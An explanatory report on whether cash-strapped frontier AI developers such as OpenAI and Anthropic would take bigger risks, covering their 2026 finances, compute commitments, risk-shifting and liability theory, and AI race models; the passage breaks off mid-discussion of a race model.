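# Would AI Developers Short of Money Take Bigger Risks? Incentives, Evidence and Safeguards

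## How AI developers are financed and what distress would look like

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two best-known developers that are not part of a larger company. Both commit to paying for computing capacity long before they know how much customers will spend, and have relied on investors to cover the shortfall. A company is in financial distress when it may be unable to meet its obligations as they fall due, whether or not it is already insolvent.

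Suppose a developer has enough cash for one more year. It can cut staff and research and try to live on its revenue. It can sell itself to a richer company. It can release a model before finishing its safety tests, hoping to earn revenue sooner. Or it can spend most of its remaining reserves on one very large training run, which might produce a leading model and attract new investment, or produce nothing that anyone will pay for.

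These choices carry two kinds of risk. The training run mainly endangers the money of owners and lenders. The early release may endanger third parties (people other than owners, lenders and customers), such as the victims of a cyberattack that the model made easier. A company could lose everything on a failed run that harms no third party, and a release that looks commercially cautious could still be dangerous. Evidence that companies short of money take bigger financial risks is therefore not by itself evidence that they take bigger risks with other people's safety.

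### Where the money comes from

Equity is money that investors pay for shares. The company never has to repay it, so it is the easiest kind of funding to have in a bad year. Anthropic raised $81.3bn by selling shares to the public in November 2026, plus $26bn in a private placement, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Investors sometimes make part of an announced sum conditional. OpenAI's investors committed $122bn in March 2026, but Amazon's $50bn commitment was split into $15bn at the start and $35bn subject to future conditions, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). A year earlier, the investors in a $40bn round could withhold up to $10bn if OpenAI failed to restructure into a for-profit company by the end of the year, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI closes $40 billion funding round, largest private tech deal on record* (2025).

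A company must repay debt on fixed dates, with interest, however business is going. OpenAI has had very little debt. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, put its debt at zero in June 2026 and its capital spending at $46m a quarter. In July Bank of America gave it a $520m credit line, according to CNA's *BofA extends first $520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO*. Suppliers bear part of the risk, even though OpenAI's own position looks very safe. OpenAI accounts for about half of the $638bn that the cloud company Oracle has under contract, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*, and Oracle would have trouble filling its data centres if OpenAI failed.

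Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7bn for the first half of 2026 in its prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explained that $72.4bn of this was a rise in the estimated value of convertible notes (loans that turn into shares on agreed terms) and similar instruments. The operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was only $693m.

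For example, an investor might lend $1bn through a note that will convert into 1% of a company worth $100bn. If the company's valuation then rises to $300bn, the note is a claim on shares worth $3bn. Accounting rules treat the note as a liability until it converts, so the company has to book a $2bn loss even though no cash has left it. Existing shareholders bear a cost, since they give up shares worth more than the loan, but the accounting loss doesn't affect whether the company can pay its bills.

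Anthropic leases chips for five years at a time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Some arrangements go through a separate company. One such company bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and has about $35bn of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29bn. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors pieced these details together from other companies' filings.

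A compute commitment is a multi-year contract to pay for computing capacity, often whether or not the customer uses it. Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110bn with Amazon over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

### Why computing bills can act like debt

Suppose a developer has $50bn of revenue, $40bn of computing bills and $5bn of other costs, which leaves it $5bn. If revenue comes in a fifth lower, at $40bn, and the developer pays only for the computing it uses, its bill drops to $32bn and it has $3bn left, assuming usage falls in step with revenue. If its contracts fix the bill at $40bn, it loses $5bn. Repayments on a large loan would have the same effect.

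Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as summarized by NDTV Profit, that customers mostly pay by usage while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Slower growth than it expects could therefore leave it short of cash to pay its bills and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements. An earlier draft of the prospectus showed $518bn of computing commitments over a decade, and Anthropic would owe about 80% of that even if it used none of the capacity, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026).

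Developers sign such contracts partly because buying too little capacity is expensive too. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeded its bookings in 2026, it bought $5bn of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

These commitments differ from debt in some ways. Some payments are due only once the supplier delivers. Some contracts can be ended early. SpaceX, the rocket and AI company, disclosed an agreement with Anthropic at $1.25bn a month that either side could end on ninety days' notice, according to capefearadvisors. A customer might also resell capacity it cannot use, though probably at a low price if the whole industry has too much.

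A developer with spare computing capacity could also use it to train models. Serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. A company whose fixed contracts oblige it to pay for chips anyway has less financial reason to cut back, because it saves little cash by cancelling a training run and spends little extra by starting one on idle machines. When customers are queueing for capacity, a training run still costs the company sales. That cost shrinks when demand falls, which is also when distress is most likely.

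### From cash strain to insolvency

A company under cash strain can still pay its bills, but its money will run out within a foreseeable time unless it raises more or spends less. The basic measure is runway, which is cash divided by net monthly outflow. A developer with $24bn that burns $2bn a month has a runway of one year. Outsiders would look for funding rounds that shrink or drag on, falling valuations, higher borrowing costs, and bills for the next twelve months that exceed cash plus likely revenue. In the United States, management must assess whether there is substantial doubt that the company can keep operating for a year after it issues its accounts. A warning of substantial doubt would be much stronger evidence of cash strain than a disappointing funding round.

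Breach of contract is more serious, and it can happen while the company still has cash. The company might miss a payment on a data-centre lease or let its cash fall below a lender's required minimum. Evidence of a breach would include a notice of default, a lender's waiver or a supplier's decision to withdraw capacity. A hurried renegotiation would be weaker evidence, since healthy companies renegotiate too. One breach can lead to others, because many loan agreements let the lender demand repayment when the borrower defaults elsewhere. For an AI developer, a dispute with a cloud supplier may well be worse than one with a bank, since the supplier controls the computers the developer needs to earn revenue.

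A company is insolvent if it cannot pay its debts when due or owes more than its assets are worth. Unpaid creditors and a bankruptcy petition would be signs of the first condition, but the second is harder to judge from published accounts. Anthropic, for example, had an accumulated deficit of $132.9bn at the end of June 2026, according to a detailed review of its prospectus by the newsletter thezvi. But $113.2bn of that came from revaluing notes and related instruments as the company became more valuable.

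### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

The evidence on Anthropic is better than the evidence on OpenAI. Anthropic has filed accounts, and most of its figures below come from the amended prospectus of November 2026, including the revenue and losses reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI has filed only confidentially, so the public depends on people who have seen its investor documents. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, written for the Wall Street Journal, drew on such documents. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) relayed reports by the Financial Times and The Information.

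The figure for OpenAI's cash is the least reliable. It comes from *OpenAI账面超千亿现金，照现在的烧钱速度还能撑多久？* (慢富生活, 2026), an AI-generated article that attributes the figure to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press.

| | OpenAI (press reports) | Anthropic (filed figures unless marked) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10bn | $16.96bn |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $10.9bn on an adjusted measure (Jin); about $13.5bn with stock-based pay (Dina) | $567m |
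| Cash at end of September | Over $100bn, unverified | About $132bn including short-term investments, before the share sale |
| Borrowing | $520m credit line from Bank of America; no filed total | Convertible notes at mid-year; about $35bn of debt in a separate chip-leasing vehicle (from other companies' filings) |
| Commitments | No filed total; about half of Oracle's $638bn under contract | $895.4bn to $900.9bn, of which about $70bn due within 12 months and $447.5bn through 2030 |
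| Latest fundraising | Up to $20bn, cut from $30bn; roughly $11bn closed by early November | $81.3bn share sale and $26bn private placement in November (press report) |

OpenAI is on course to burn $45bn in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40bn in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). If it really held $100bn at the end of September, that would last more than two years. The $100bn figure is at least plausible. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) reported that OpenAI ended 2025 with about $40bn. Adding the $87bn of the March round that was not subject to Amazon's conditions, and subtracting the entire year's burn, leaves $82bn, assuming that the other investors paid in full.

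However, the runway depends heavily on OpenAI's revenue forecast. Early in 2026 OpenAI expected to burn $25bn that year and $57bn the next, a total of $82bn. It now expects to burn $85bn over the same two years. The total has hardly changed only because OpenAI has raised its forecast of 2027 revenue from about $62bn to $105bn. If revenue matched the old forecast and spending matched the new one, OpenAI would burn about $83bn in 2027 instead of $40bn. This is a rough upper bound, because some costs would fall with usage, but a burn of that size would use up most of the cash.

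Investors have become harder to persuade. TechCentral.ie (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI set out in September to raise $30bn at a valuation of at least $1.4tn, then lowered its targets to $20bn and $1.25tn and moved its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027. It had received roughly $11bn by 6 November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which linked the cut to a wider fall in AI shares. The round was still open in early December. The headline of Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, overstates the facts, since the article describes no missed payment or broken contract. A company with two years of cash can have a bad funding round without being close to insolvency.

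Reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue (usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) also conflict. In late September the press put it near $70bn. On 8 October the Financial Times put it near $50bn, citing documents that OpenAI had shared with investors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled*. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) offers one explanation, that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships to allow a comparison with Anthropic, which counts sales made through cloud partners. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* offers another, that investors took an August estimate of $40bn and added 70% growth.

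OpenAI's quarterly revenue of $10bn supports the lower figure. An annual pace of $50bn means about $4.2bn in September, which leaves $5.8bn for July and August. A pace of $70bn would mean $5.8bn in September and only $4.2bn for July and August combined, less per month than OpenAI earned in the second quarter. So $50bn is the figure to use under OpenAI's own way of counting, and there is no sign that $20bn of sales disappeared. Partner sales are also counted differently, so the figures in the table's revenue row are not strictly comparable.

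Anthropic is in nearly the opposite position, with plenty of cash now and very large bills later. Its September cash and the proceeds of its November share sales total about $239bn, before fees and spending since then. That is more than three times what it owes over the next twelve months. It made an operating loss in the third quarter only because of a $2bn non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn.

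Anthropic is relying on growth to recoup its commitments. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimated that this would take annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the company could struggle to honour the commitments if demand for its products is nearing saturation. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after more than 140% in the second.

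Press reports give several totals for these commitments, and they measure different things. Reuters took the $518bn from an early confidential draft. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) pointed out that a later tally of $807bn mixed firm commitments with potential spending on different terms. The $895bn is Anthropic's own total. It excludes a further $125bn to $150bn that the company plans to spend on Google's chips, because those deals have no fixed dollar amount.

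### Developers with a rich parent

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gets the money for its research and computers from its parent company, so it does not have to find its own investors. The parent draws these funds largely from businesses that earn money whether or not a given model succeeds. For a unit funded this way, the nearest thing to distress would be the parent deciding to cut its budget or close it.

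Independent AI developers differ from large technology companies less in the size of their reserves than in having no other business to fall back on when AI revenue disappoints. At the end of June 2026, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies other than banks that held more cash than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI. Google also turns to outside investors, and *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) noted that in June it was planning to raise $80bn for its AI build-out. The rating agency S&P Global made a similar point about other businesses when it downgraded Oracle, saying that Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division have internal work that could absorb spare capacity, as well as deeper reserves. S&P still expected a collapse of OpenAI to seriously damage their balance sheets, The Decoder reported.

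## What economic theory predicts: gambling, cutting back or holding on to cash

Economic theory suggests that a developer in financial distress may gamble on a training run, cut back, or hold on to its cash until investors offer better terms, depending on the conditions. The best-known argument predicts gambling and applies when a company may be unable to repay its debts.

### How debt rewards a long shot

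The owners of a company have limited liability, so they can lose no more than they invested. In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling imagined an entrepreneur who puts $10,000 into a company and wants to borrow $100m. He would have a strong incentive to choose projects with very high payoffs, even if they would probably fail, because he would keep most of the gains and the lenders would bear most of the losses. Jensen and Meckling compared this to playing poker with borrowed money and thought lenders would refuse such a loan. Economists call this behaviour risk shifting, or asset substitution.

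A company that borrowed sensibly can end up in the same position if its owners start with a large stake but lose most of it when revenue disappoints. If the company then bets on a long shot because it will probably fail otherwise, economists call this gambling for resurrection.

The incentive comes from how owners and lenders divide the company's value. Let V be what the company's assets are worth when its debt falls due, and D what it owes. If V is larger than D, the owners repay the debt and keep the difference. If V is smaller, they hand the company over to the lenders and get nothing. So the owners receive max(V − D, 0), and the lenders receive V or D, whichever is smaller.

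The owners' payoff is the same as that of a call option, the right to buy something at a fixed price on a fixed date. In effect, shareholders have the right to buy the company back from its lenders for D. The economist Robert Merton used this likeness to value risky debt in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt* (1974), which became the standard reference for the method.

Options become more valuable when the underlying asset becomes more volatile. Suppose a company owes $10bn. If its assets are certain to be worth $10bn, the lenders get all of it and the owners get nothing. If the assets are equally likely to be worth $5bn or $15bn, the owners get $2.5bn on average and the lenders get $7.5bn. If they are equally likely to be worth nothing or $20bn, the owners and lenders each get $5bn on average. The company's average value is $10bn in all three cases, but in the last, half of it has moved from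 the lenders to the owners.

### A worked example

A developer has a debt due in a year and two possible plans. The cautious plan leaves the company worth $11bn for certain. The other plan spends its reserves on a training run, with a 20% chance of leaving the company worth $30bn and an 80% chance of leaving it worth $1bn. The company would be worth $6.8bn on average under the second plan, so without debt it would choose the cautious one. The table shows what owners and lenders can expect at three levels of debt, if we ignore interest and assume that everyone cares only about average outcomes.

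| Debt | Owners, cautious plan | Owners, training run | Lenders, cautious plan | Lenders, training run | Chance of full repayment, cautious plan | Chance of full repayment, training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $9bn | $5.6bn | $2bn | $1.2bn | 100% | 20% |
| $9bn | $2bn | $4.2bn | $9bn | $2.6bn | 100% | 20% |
| $12bn | $0 | $3.6bn | $11bn | $3.2bn | 0% | 20% |

With a debt of $12bn, the owners get nothing if they choose caution. The run gives them a 20% chance of keeping $18bn, which is worth $3.6bn on average. Lenders can expect $3.2bn from the run instead of $11bn, so they lose $7.8bn. Of that, $3.6bn goes to the owners and the other $4.2bn is lost, because the run is worth less on average than caution.

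In Jensen and Meckling's general version of this condition, owners gain from switching to a worse project when they take more value from lenders than the switch destroys. In the example, the owners take $7.8bn from lenders and the switch destroys $4.2bn, so the owners gain $3.6bn.

The odds hardly matter to owners who have nothing left to lose. If the run had a 1% chance of success instead of 20%, they would still expect $0.18bn from it and nothing from caution, even though the company would lose $9.7bn of value on average.

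If the debt were only $2bn, the owners would have $9bn to lose and would refuse the run. At a debt of $6.25bn, the two plans are equally good for them. A cautious company with that much debt would still be worth $4.75bn more than it owed, so owners can start to prefer the gamble well before the company is insolvent.

In an interview with Mitchell, published as *Model Mind* (2004), Merton said that anyone who buys risky debt is making a safe loan and also guaranteeing the borrower's assets. The guarantee covers any shortfall between the value of the assets and the debt. With a debt of $12bn, it costs the lenders $1bn if the owners choose the cautious project and $8.8bn on average if they choose the gamble. Sometimes a separate company provides the guarantee, as Broadcom does for most of the debt behind Anthropic's leased Google chips.

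Jensen and Meckling pointed out that lenders who expect the company to choose the riskier project will pay less for its debt, so the owners bear the loss. In the example, a company that promises to repay $12bn could borrow only $3.2bn, about half of what it could borrow by promising just under $6.25bn. A company therefore has good reason not to start out with so much debt. The theory is more worrying for a company that borrowed when its prospects were good and then unexpectedly lost value, because its lenders have already handed over the money.

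### Harm to people outside the company

So far the run has risked only money. Suppose it also has a 5% chance of causing $100bn of damage to third parties, whether or not it succeeds commercially, and the cautious plan carries no such risk. The run's expected damage is $5bn.

For the owners of the company that owes $12bn, this risk lowers the expected payoff from the run by only about $0.18bn, from $3.6bn to $3.42bn, and they still choose the run. They would get nothing in 80% of cases anyway. In the other 20%, the most the damage could cost them is the $18bn they would otherwise have kept. Even if the law put the victims ahead of all the lenders, the company could pay them only $0.34bn on average of the expected $5bn in damage.

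Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed this weakness of liability law. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident costing $100,000 will treat it exactly like one costing $30,000. Likewise, an electric utility with assets of $100m might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the utility can't lose more than its $100m.

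In Shavell's model, a company chooses how much care to take, at a cost of x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), which would cause harm L. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)L. A company that must pay for any harm it causes, but has assets of only y, will instead minimize x + p(x)y, assuming it considers only average costs. If y is less than L, the company takes too little care. It takes none if its assets are low enough, and above that point its care rises with its assets.

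For example, a safety test might cost $1bn and lower the chance of the $100bn harm from 5% to 2%. It would prevent $3bn of expected damage, so it is worth doing. A developer whose owners have $60bn at stake would run the test, because it would reduce their expected loss by $1.8bn. A developer whose owners have $20bn at stake would skip it, because it would save them only $0.6bn. Owners need about $33bn at stake for the test to be worth its cost to them.

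Under a negligence rule, a company has to pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Shavell found that the problem is milder under this rule, because a company can avoid liability by being careful. In the example, a developer that does the test would owe nothing even if an accident happened, so the test is worthwhile for any developer with more than $20bn at stake. However, courts would have to know which tests a careful developer would have done. Developers also wouldn't have to pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable care, so they may take on too many dangerous projects.

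A solvent developer has the same problem if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose an AI model could help someone cause a pandemic that does $5tn of damage. A developer worth $1tn would count at most a fifth of that harm as its own potential loss. If its value had fallen to $50bn before the pandemic, it would count at most 1%. Financial distress therefore widens an existing gap between the harm a developer could cause and the loss it would expect to bear. Even $1tn is a generous figure, since most of an AI developer's market value comes from expected growth, and much of it would probably vanish after such a disaster.

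Trout (2025), who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, concluded in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the large technology companies could easily pay a $20bn claim, but that most start-ups, probably including Anthropic, could not. He chose $20bn because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. His conclusion is out of date for Anthropic, which has had about $239bn since its share sale and could pay even a $100bn claim out of cash. If OpenAI really has just over $100bn, a claim that size would use up nearly all of it. These two companies would therefore be unable to pay only if the harm were on the scale of a pandemic, or if smaller harm came after they had spent their reserves.

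### When distress lowers or raises care

Shavell's model treats care as effort rather than money. If care costs money, a company that may go bankrupt also has a reason to spend more on it, an effect Trout attributes to the economist T. Randolph Beard. The company spends partly at the expense of its creditors or victims, who might otherwise get the money.

The company with $12bn of debt illustrates this. Its owners would get nothing from a failed run, with or without the $1bn safety test, so the test costs them only $0.2bn on average and lenders bear the rest. The test preserves about $0.11bn of the owners' expected payoff, so they would still skip it, but they would do it if it cost half as much. This assumes the company has the cash to spare. If paying for the test meant the company could not afford the training run, the owners would give up far more than $0.2bn.

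A company that fails also loses its future profits. Trout summarizes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017) that accounts for this loss. In the model, if an accident is the main threat to the company's survival, the company may take even more care than one with unlimited assets. But if weak profits are the main threat, it takes less care than the judgment-proof problem alone would predict, because each dollar it spends on safety brings bankruptcy closer.

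A developer that is short of cash usually has to worry about weak profits first, so this model predicts that it will take less care. Evans and Gilpatric assumed, however, that profits cluster around one typical result. They acknowledged that a major product launch may instead end in either great success or failure, in which case the relation between assets and care becomes irregular. A very large training run is much like such a launch.

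The model also assumes that safety only adds to costs. Trout notes that this is reasonable for harm to outsiders but doubtful for harm to customers, who may pay more for a safer product. A developer looking for savings would therefore have more reason to cut the safety work that protects outsiders than the work that makes its models reliable for customers.

Trout doubts that a lack of assets is the main problem with developers' incentives. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't act very differently if their companies had to hold $20bn in case of an accident. He may well be right, since they also care about things like beating their rivals. But his argument concerns companies that can still raise money easily, so it is little help in predicting what an executive would do with six months of cash left.

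### Why owners may refuse to invest

Debt can also make a company invest too little, a problem economists call debt overhang. In *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, Myers (1976) considered a company with a good investment opportunity that expires before its debt falls due. The owners would have to put in new money, and they will do so only if the project is worth more than its cost plus the promised debt payment, because the lenders get paid first. The company therefore passes up some projects that are worth more than they cost.

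The developer that owes $12bn would be worth $11bn under the cautious plan. Its engineers propose a cheaper way of running its models, which would cost the owners $2bn and add $2.5bn to the company's value for certain. The company would then be worth $13.5bn, leaving the owners with $1.5bn after repaying the debt. The lenders would gain $1bn without paying anything. So the owners refuse, even though the project would create $0.5bn of value. It would have to add $3bn for them to break even.

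The same owners wanted to gamble on a training run worth far less than the cautious option. They would have paid for that run with reserves that would otherwise have gone to the lenders, whereas the efficiency project needs their own money. If the run required $5bn of new money from shareholders, they would refuse to fund it too, because they expect only $3.6bn from it. Risk shifting thus predicts how owners will use cash already in the company, and debt overhang predicts whether they will add more.

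Myers's broad idea of investment included maintenance, marketing, employee training and research, all of which a company has to keep paying for to stay valuable. An AI developer's safety research fits this description, since it costs money now and much of its benefit comes later. If that benefit would go mainly to creditors or to people outside the company, the owners of a distressed developer have little reason to pay for the research. Cutting back can therefore endanger third parties even though it looks financially cautious.

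Debt overhang does not arise in Myers's model if the debt falls due before the company has to decide whether to invest. Either the owners repay and keep the project, or the lenders take over and invest themselves. Lenders could also accept a smaller repayment so that the owners have a reason to invest. The published version, *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977), counts the expense of such remedies among the costs of risky debt. In the efficiency example, lenders who reduced the debt from $12bn to $11.4bn would get $11.4bn instead of the $11bn they could otherwise expect, and the owners would make $0.1bn. Such a deal may be hard to reach with dozens of lenders and suppliers.

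Myers also concluded that companies whose value lies mainly in future opportunities can support much less debt than companies that already own valuable assets. This fits AI developers quite well. OpenAI, for example, has raised almost all its money by selling shares.

### Why a company may hold on to its cash

A developer without debts could still be short of money. It would have reason to be cautious, because it has to consider whether it can raise more later and at what price.

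Outside investors usually know less about a company than its managers do. Myers and Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have*, showed that a company may refuse to sell shares for this reason, even if that means passing up a valuable project. Suppose investors think a developer is equally likely to be worth $50bn or $150bn. Its managers know it is worth $150bn, and they need $10bn for a project that will be worth $12bn. Investors would value the company at the average, $100bn, plus $12bn for the project, and ask for about 8.9% of the shares in return for their $10bn. Afterwards, the company is worth $162bn and the existing owners' 91.1% is worth $147.5bn, less than the $150bn they would have had without the project.

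If good companies refuse to sell shares on such terms, investors will suspect that the companies that do sell are bad. Raising money in a hurry is then especially expensive, which gives managers a reason to keep cash in the company.

A simple example also shows how much waiting can be worth. A hypothetical developer has $6bn in cash. Next year it expects to find a project that costs $6bn and is worth $10bn, but there is only a 50% chance that investors will fund it. If the developer spends its $6bn now, it has a 50% chance of missing out on $4bn of profit, or $2bn on average. Whatever it buys now must therefore be worth at least $8bn. A $6bn training run worth $7bn would be profitable for a company with plenty of cash, but this developer would do better to wait.

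The same reasoning favours projects that pay back quickly. A developer short of cash might postpone a large training run, but it might also release an existing model before finishing its safety tests, because sales would bring in cash within weeks.

Reputation gives owners another reason not to gamble with lenders' money. With $9bn of debt, the owners in the worked example gain $2.2bn more from the run than from caution. But if lenders then expected the company to gamble every time, they would set their terms to reflect that, and the owners would bear the $4.2bn of lost value on each later loan of this kind. Owners who expect to take even one more such loan would do better to be cautious. AI developers return to investors often, so this should give them some reason for caution.

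Concern for reputation restrains owners least when the temptation to gamble is greatest. If the company owes $12bn, the cautious plan leaves the owners without a company, so they have no access to future loans to protect. Reputation can still matter to them as individuals, since a founder who has wasted lenders' money on a hopeless project may find it hard to fund another company.

### What tips the balance

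Owners have less reason to gamble when the debt falls due later, because the company's value may rise above the debt in the meantime. In the worked example, the cautious company was certain to be worth $11bn when its debt of $12bn fell due. Suppose instead that the debt falls due in three years, and that by then ordinary market changes will leave the cautious company worth either $19bn or $3bn, with equal probability. The average is still $11bn, but the owners can now expect $3.5bn from caution, almost as much as the $3.6bn they expect from the run, so they may decide to wait.

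A very near deadline can rule out the run too. A training run takes months, and the company then has to sell the model. If a large payment is due in six weeks, a run can help only if investors or creditors give the company more time because they expect a better model. An early release is quicker, so as the deadline approaches, the danger may shift from a reckless training run to a hurried launch.

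At every stage, the risks owners take depend on how much they still have to lose. Owners with a large stake behave much like owners of a company without debt, and they also count more of any harm to third parties as their own loss. But the value of that stake may rest on expected growth rather than cash. If investors stop believing in that growth, the stake can shrink within weeks while the company's bills stay the same. Funding that depends on reaching a milestone can also reward long shots, because narrowly missing the target pays no more than missing it widely.

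Who makes the decision also matters. Jensen and Meckling noted that managers who expect lenders to fire them in a bankruptcy have a reason to avoid one, even at the owners' expense. Myers likewise mentioned that managers may avoid heavy borrowing to protect their jobs. In the worked example, this makes managers more cautious than owners only when debts are between $6.25bn and $11bn, although people often assume it always does. In that range, the company is certain to survive if it is cautious and would probably fail if it went ahead with the run, so managers who mainly want to keep their jobs would resist what the owners want. Above $11bn, the company is certain to fail if it is cautious and has a 20% chance of surviving if it goes ahead, so these managers want the run as much as the owners do.

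A sale to a richer company could change the managers' minds if it let them keep their jobs. Owning a large stake in their own company could also change their minds, because it would give them the owners' incentives as well as their own.

Lenders who take control have the opposite bias. They receive at most what they are owed, so they gain nothing extra if the company does very well. Suppose a different training run would leave the company worth either $29bn or $1bn, with equal probability. The company would be worth $15bn on average, more than the $11bn from caution. But lenders who are owed $12bn would expect only $6.5bn from the run, so they would block it. Jensen and Meckling mentioned this danger in a footnote. Giving lenders more power reduces gambling, but it may also stop some risks that are worth taking.

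A developer can gamble only with the cash and computing capacity it still controls, so one that has already spent its reserves may want to try a long shot but be unable to. Gambling for resurrection is therefore most likely when a company still has substantial reserves but caution would leave its owners with little.

### A developer with little debt and large computing bills

This reasoning doesn't seem to apply to a developer with almost no loans or bonds, since its owners bear nearly all of its financial losses. They have no reason to prefer a risky training run that is worth less than a more cautious option. They may still choose a very risky run because they think it is worth more, as a company with plenty of money might. A large bet alone is therefore weak evidence of risk shifting.

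Compute commitments change this, though by less than their full value. A $20bn contract for computing capacity imposes no net cost if the capacity earns at least $20bn. If demand falls and the developer can get only $12bn from using or reselling the capacity, the contract works like an $8bn debt. In the worked example, that would be enough to make the owners prefer the run. Unlike ordinary debt, which is fixed in size, this debt appears only when the developer is already doing badly.

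The suppliers then take the place of the lenders. If a developer gambles and fails, its cloud provider loses future payments and gets back chips that may be hard to rent out.

Idle chips make the gamble easier to fund, because the developer must pay for them anyway and training on them uses little extra cash. But the supplier can cut off access after a missed payment, so the developer may be able to gamble only while it keeps paying its computing bills.

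Debt overhang can deter new investors in such a company. Suppose a developer needs $5bn to meet its computing bills, and its contracts will cost far more than the computing capacity is worth. Much of the new money would go towards paying suppliers what they are owed. Investors will provide the $5bn only if they expect their own shares to be worth at least that much afterwards, so they may refuse to save a business that would be worth saving if its contracts were smaller. The developer would then have to cut its spending, renegotiate or sell itself.

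In December 2026 Anthropic has ample cash for now, and OpenAI's owners would lose an enormous amount if it failed, so neither company is in the position of the one that owed $12bn. In theory, both companies' owners therefore have little reason to gamble at their creditors' expense. They have more reason to protect their access to future funding, which may mean spending less, bringing in revenue sooner, or both. Both companies could still cause far more harm than they could pay for, and the incentive to neglect that harm doesn't depend on whether they have debt.

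## Race models and experiments on falling behind

A developer with no debt and plenty of cash may still cut corners on safety if it expects a rival to finish first. Researchers have modeled this pressure and studied parts of it in experiments with volunteers. The models below contain no loans, investors or cash balances, so any risk taking they predict comes from competition alone.

### Why a close rival makes caution expensive

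In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its project has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

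A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards that team. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the gap between them is Δ. The weaker team can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s, the weaker team gets about s − Δ by overtaking and s(1 − e) by letting the leader win, where e is the teams' enmity. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race. At an enmity of 1, a leader with a gap of 0.9 runs a 10% risk of disaster, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 runs an 80% risk.

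In this version, the weaker team never wins, but it creates danger when it is close enough that the leader cuts safety to stay ahead. But if teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones choose less safety. For example, with two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
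|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The percentages are high because a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by having the greatest possible skill. If skill mattered more, the risk would fall. So the model is useful for predicting the direction of each effect but not its size.

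Its conclusion about information is less certain. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a similar race between states. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and ease off, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The paper concludes that public information is usually less risky than private information.

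### When a laggard gambles and when it waits

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single decision. A real developer can also wait, learn more and release a safer system later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, adds this choice to a race between two states.

Each state in the model has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level in each period. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At the third level the technology is perfectly safe. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if either causes a disaster. Stafford and colleagues assumed that e is less than 1, so even bitter rivals would rather lose than have a disaster.

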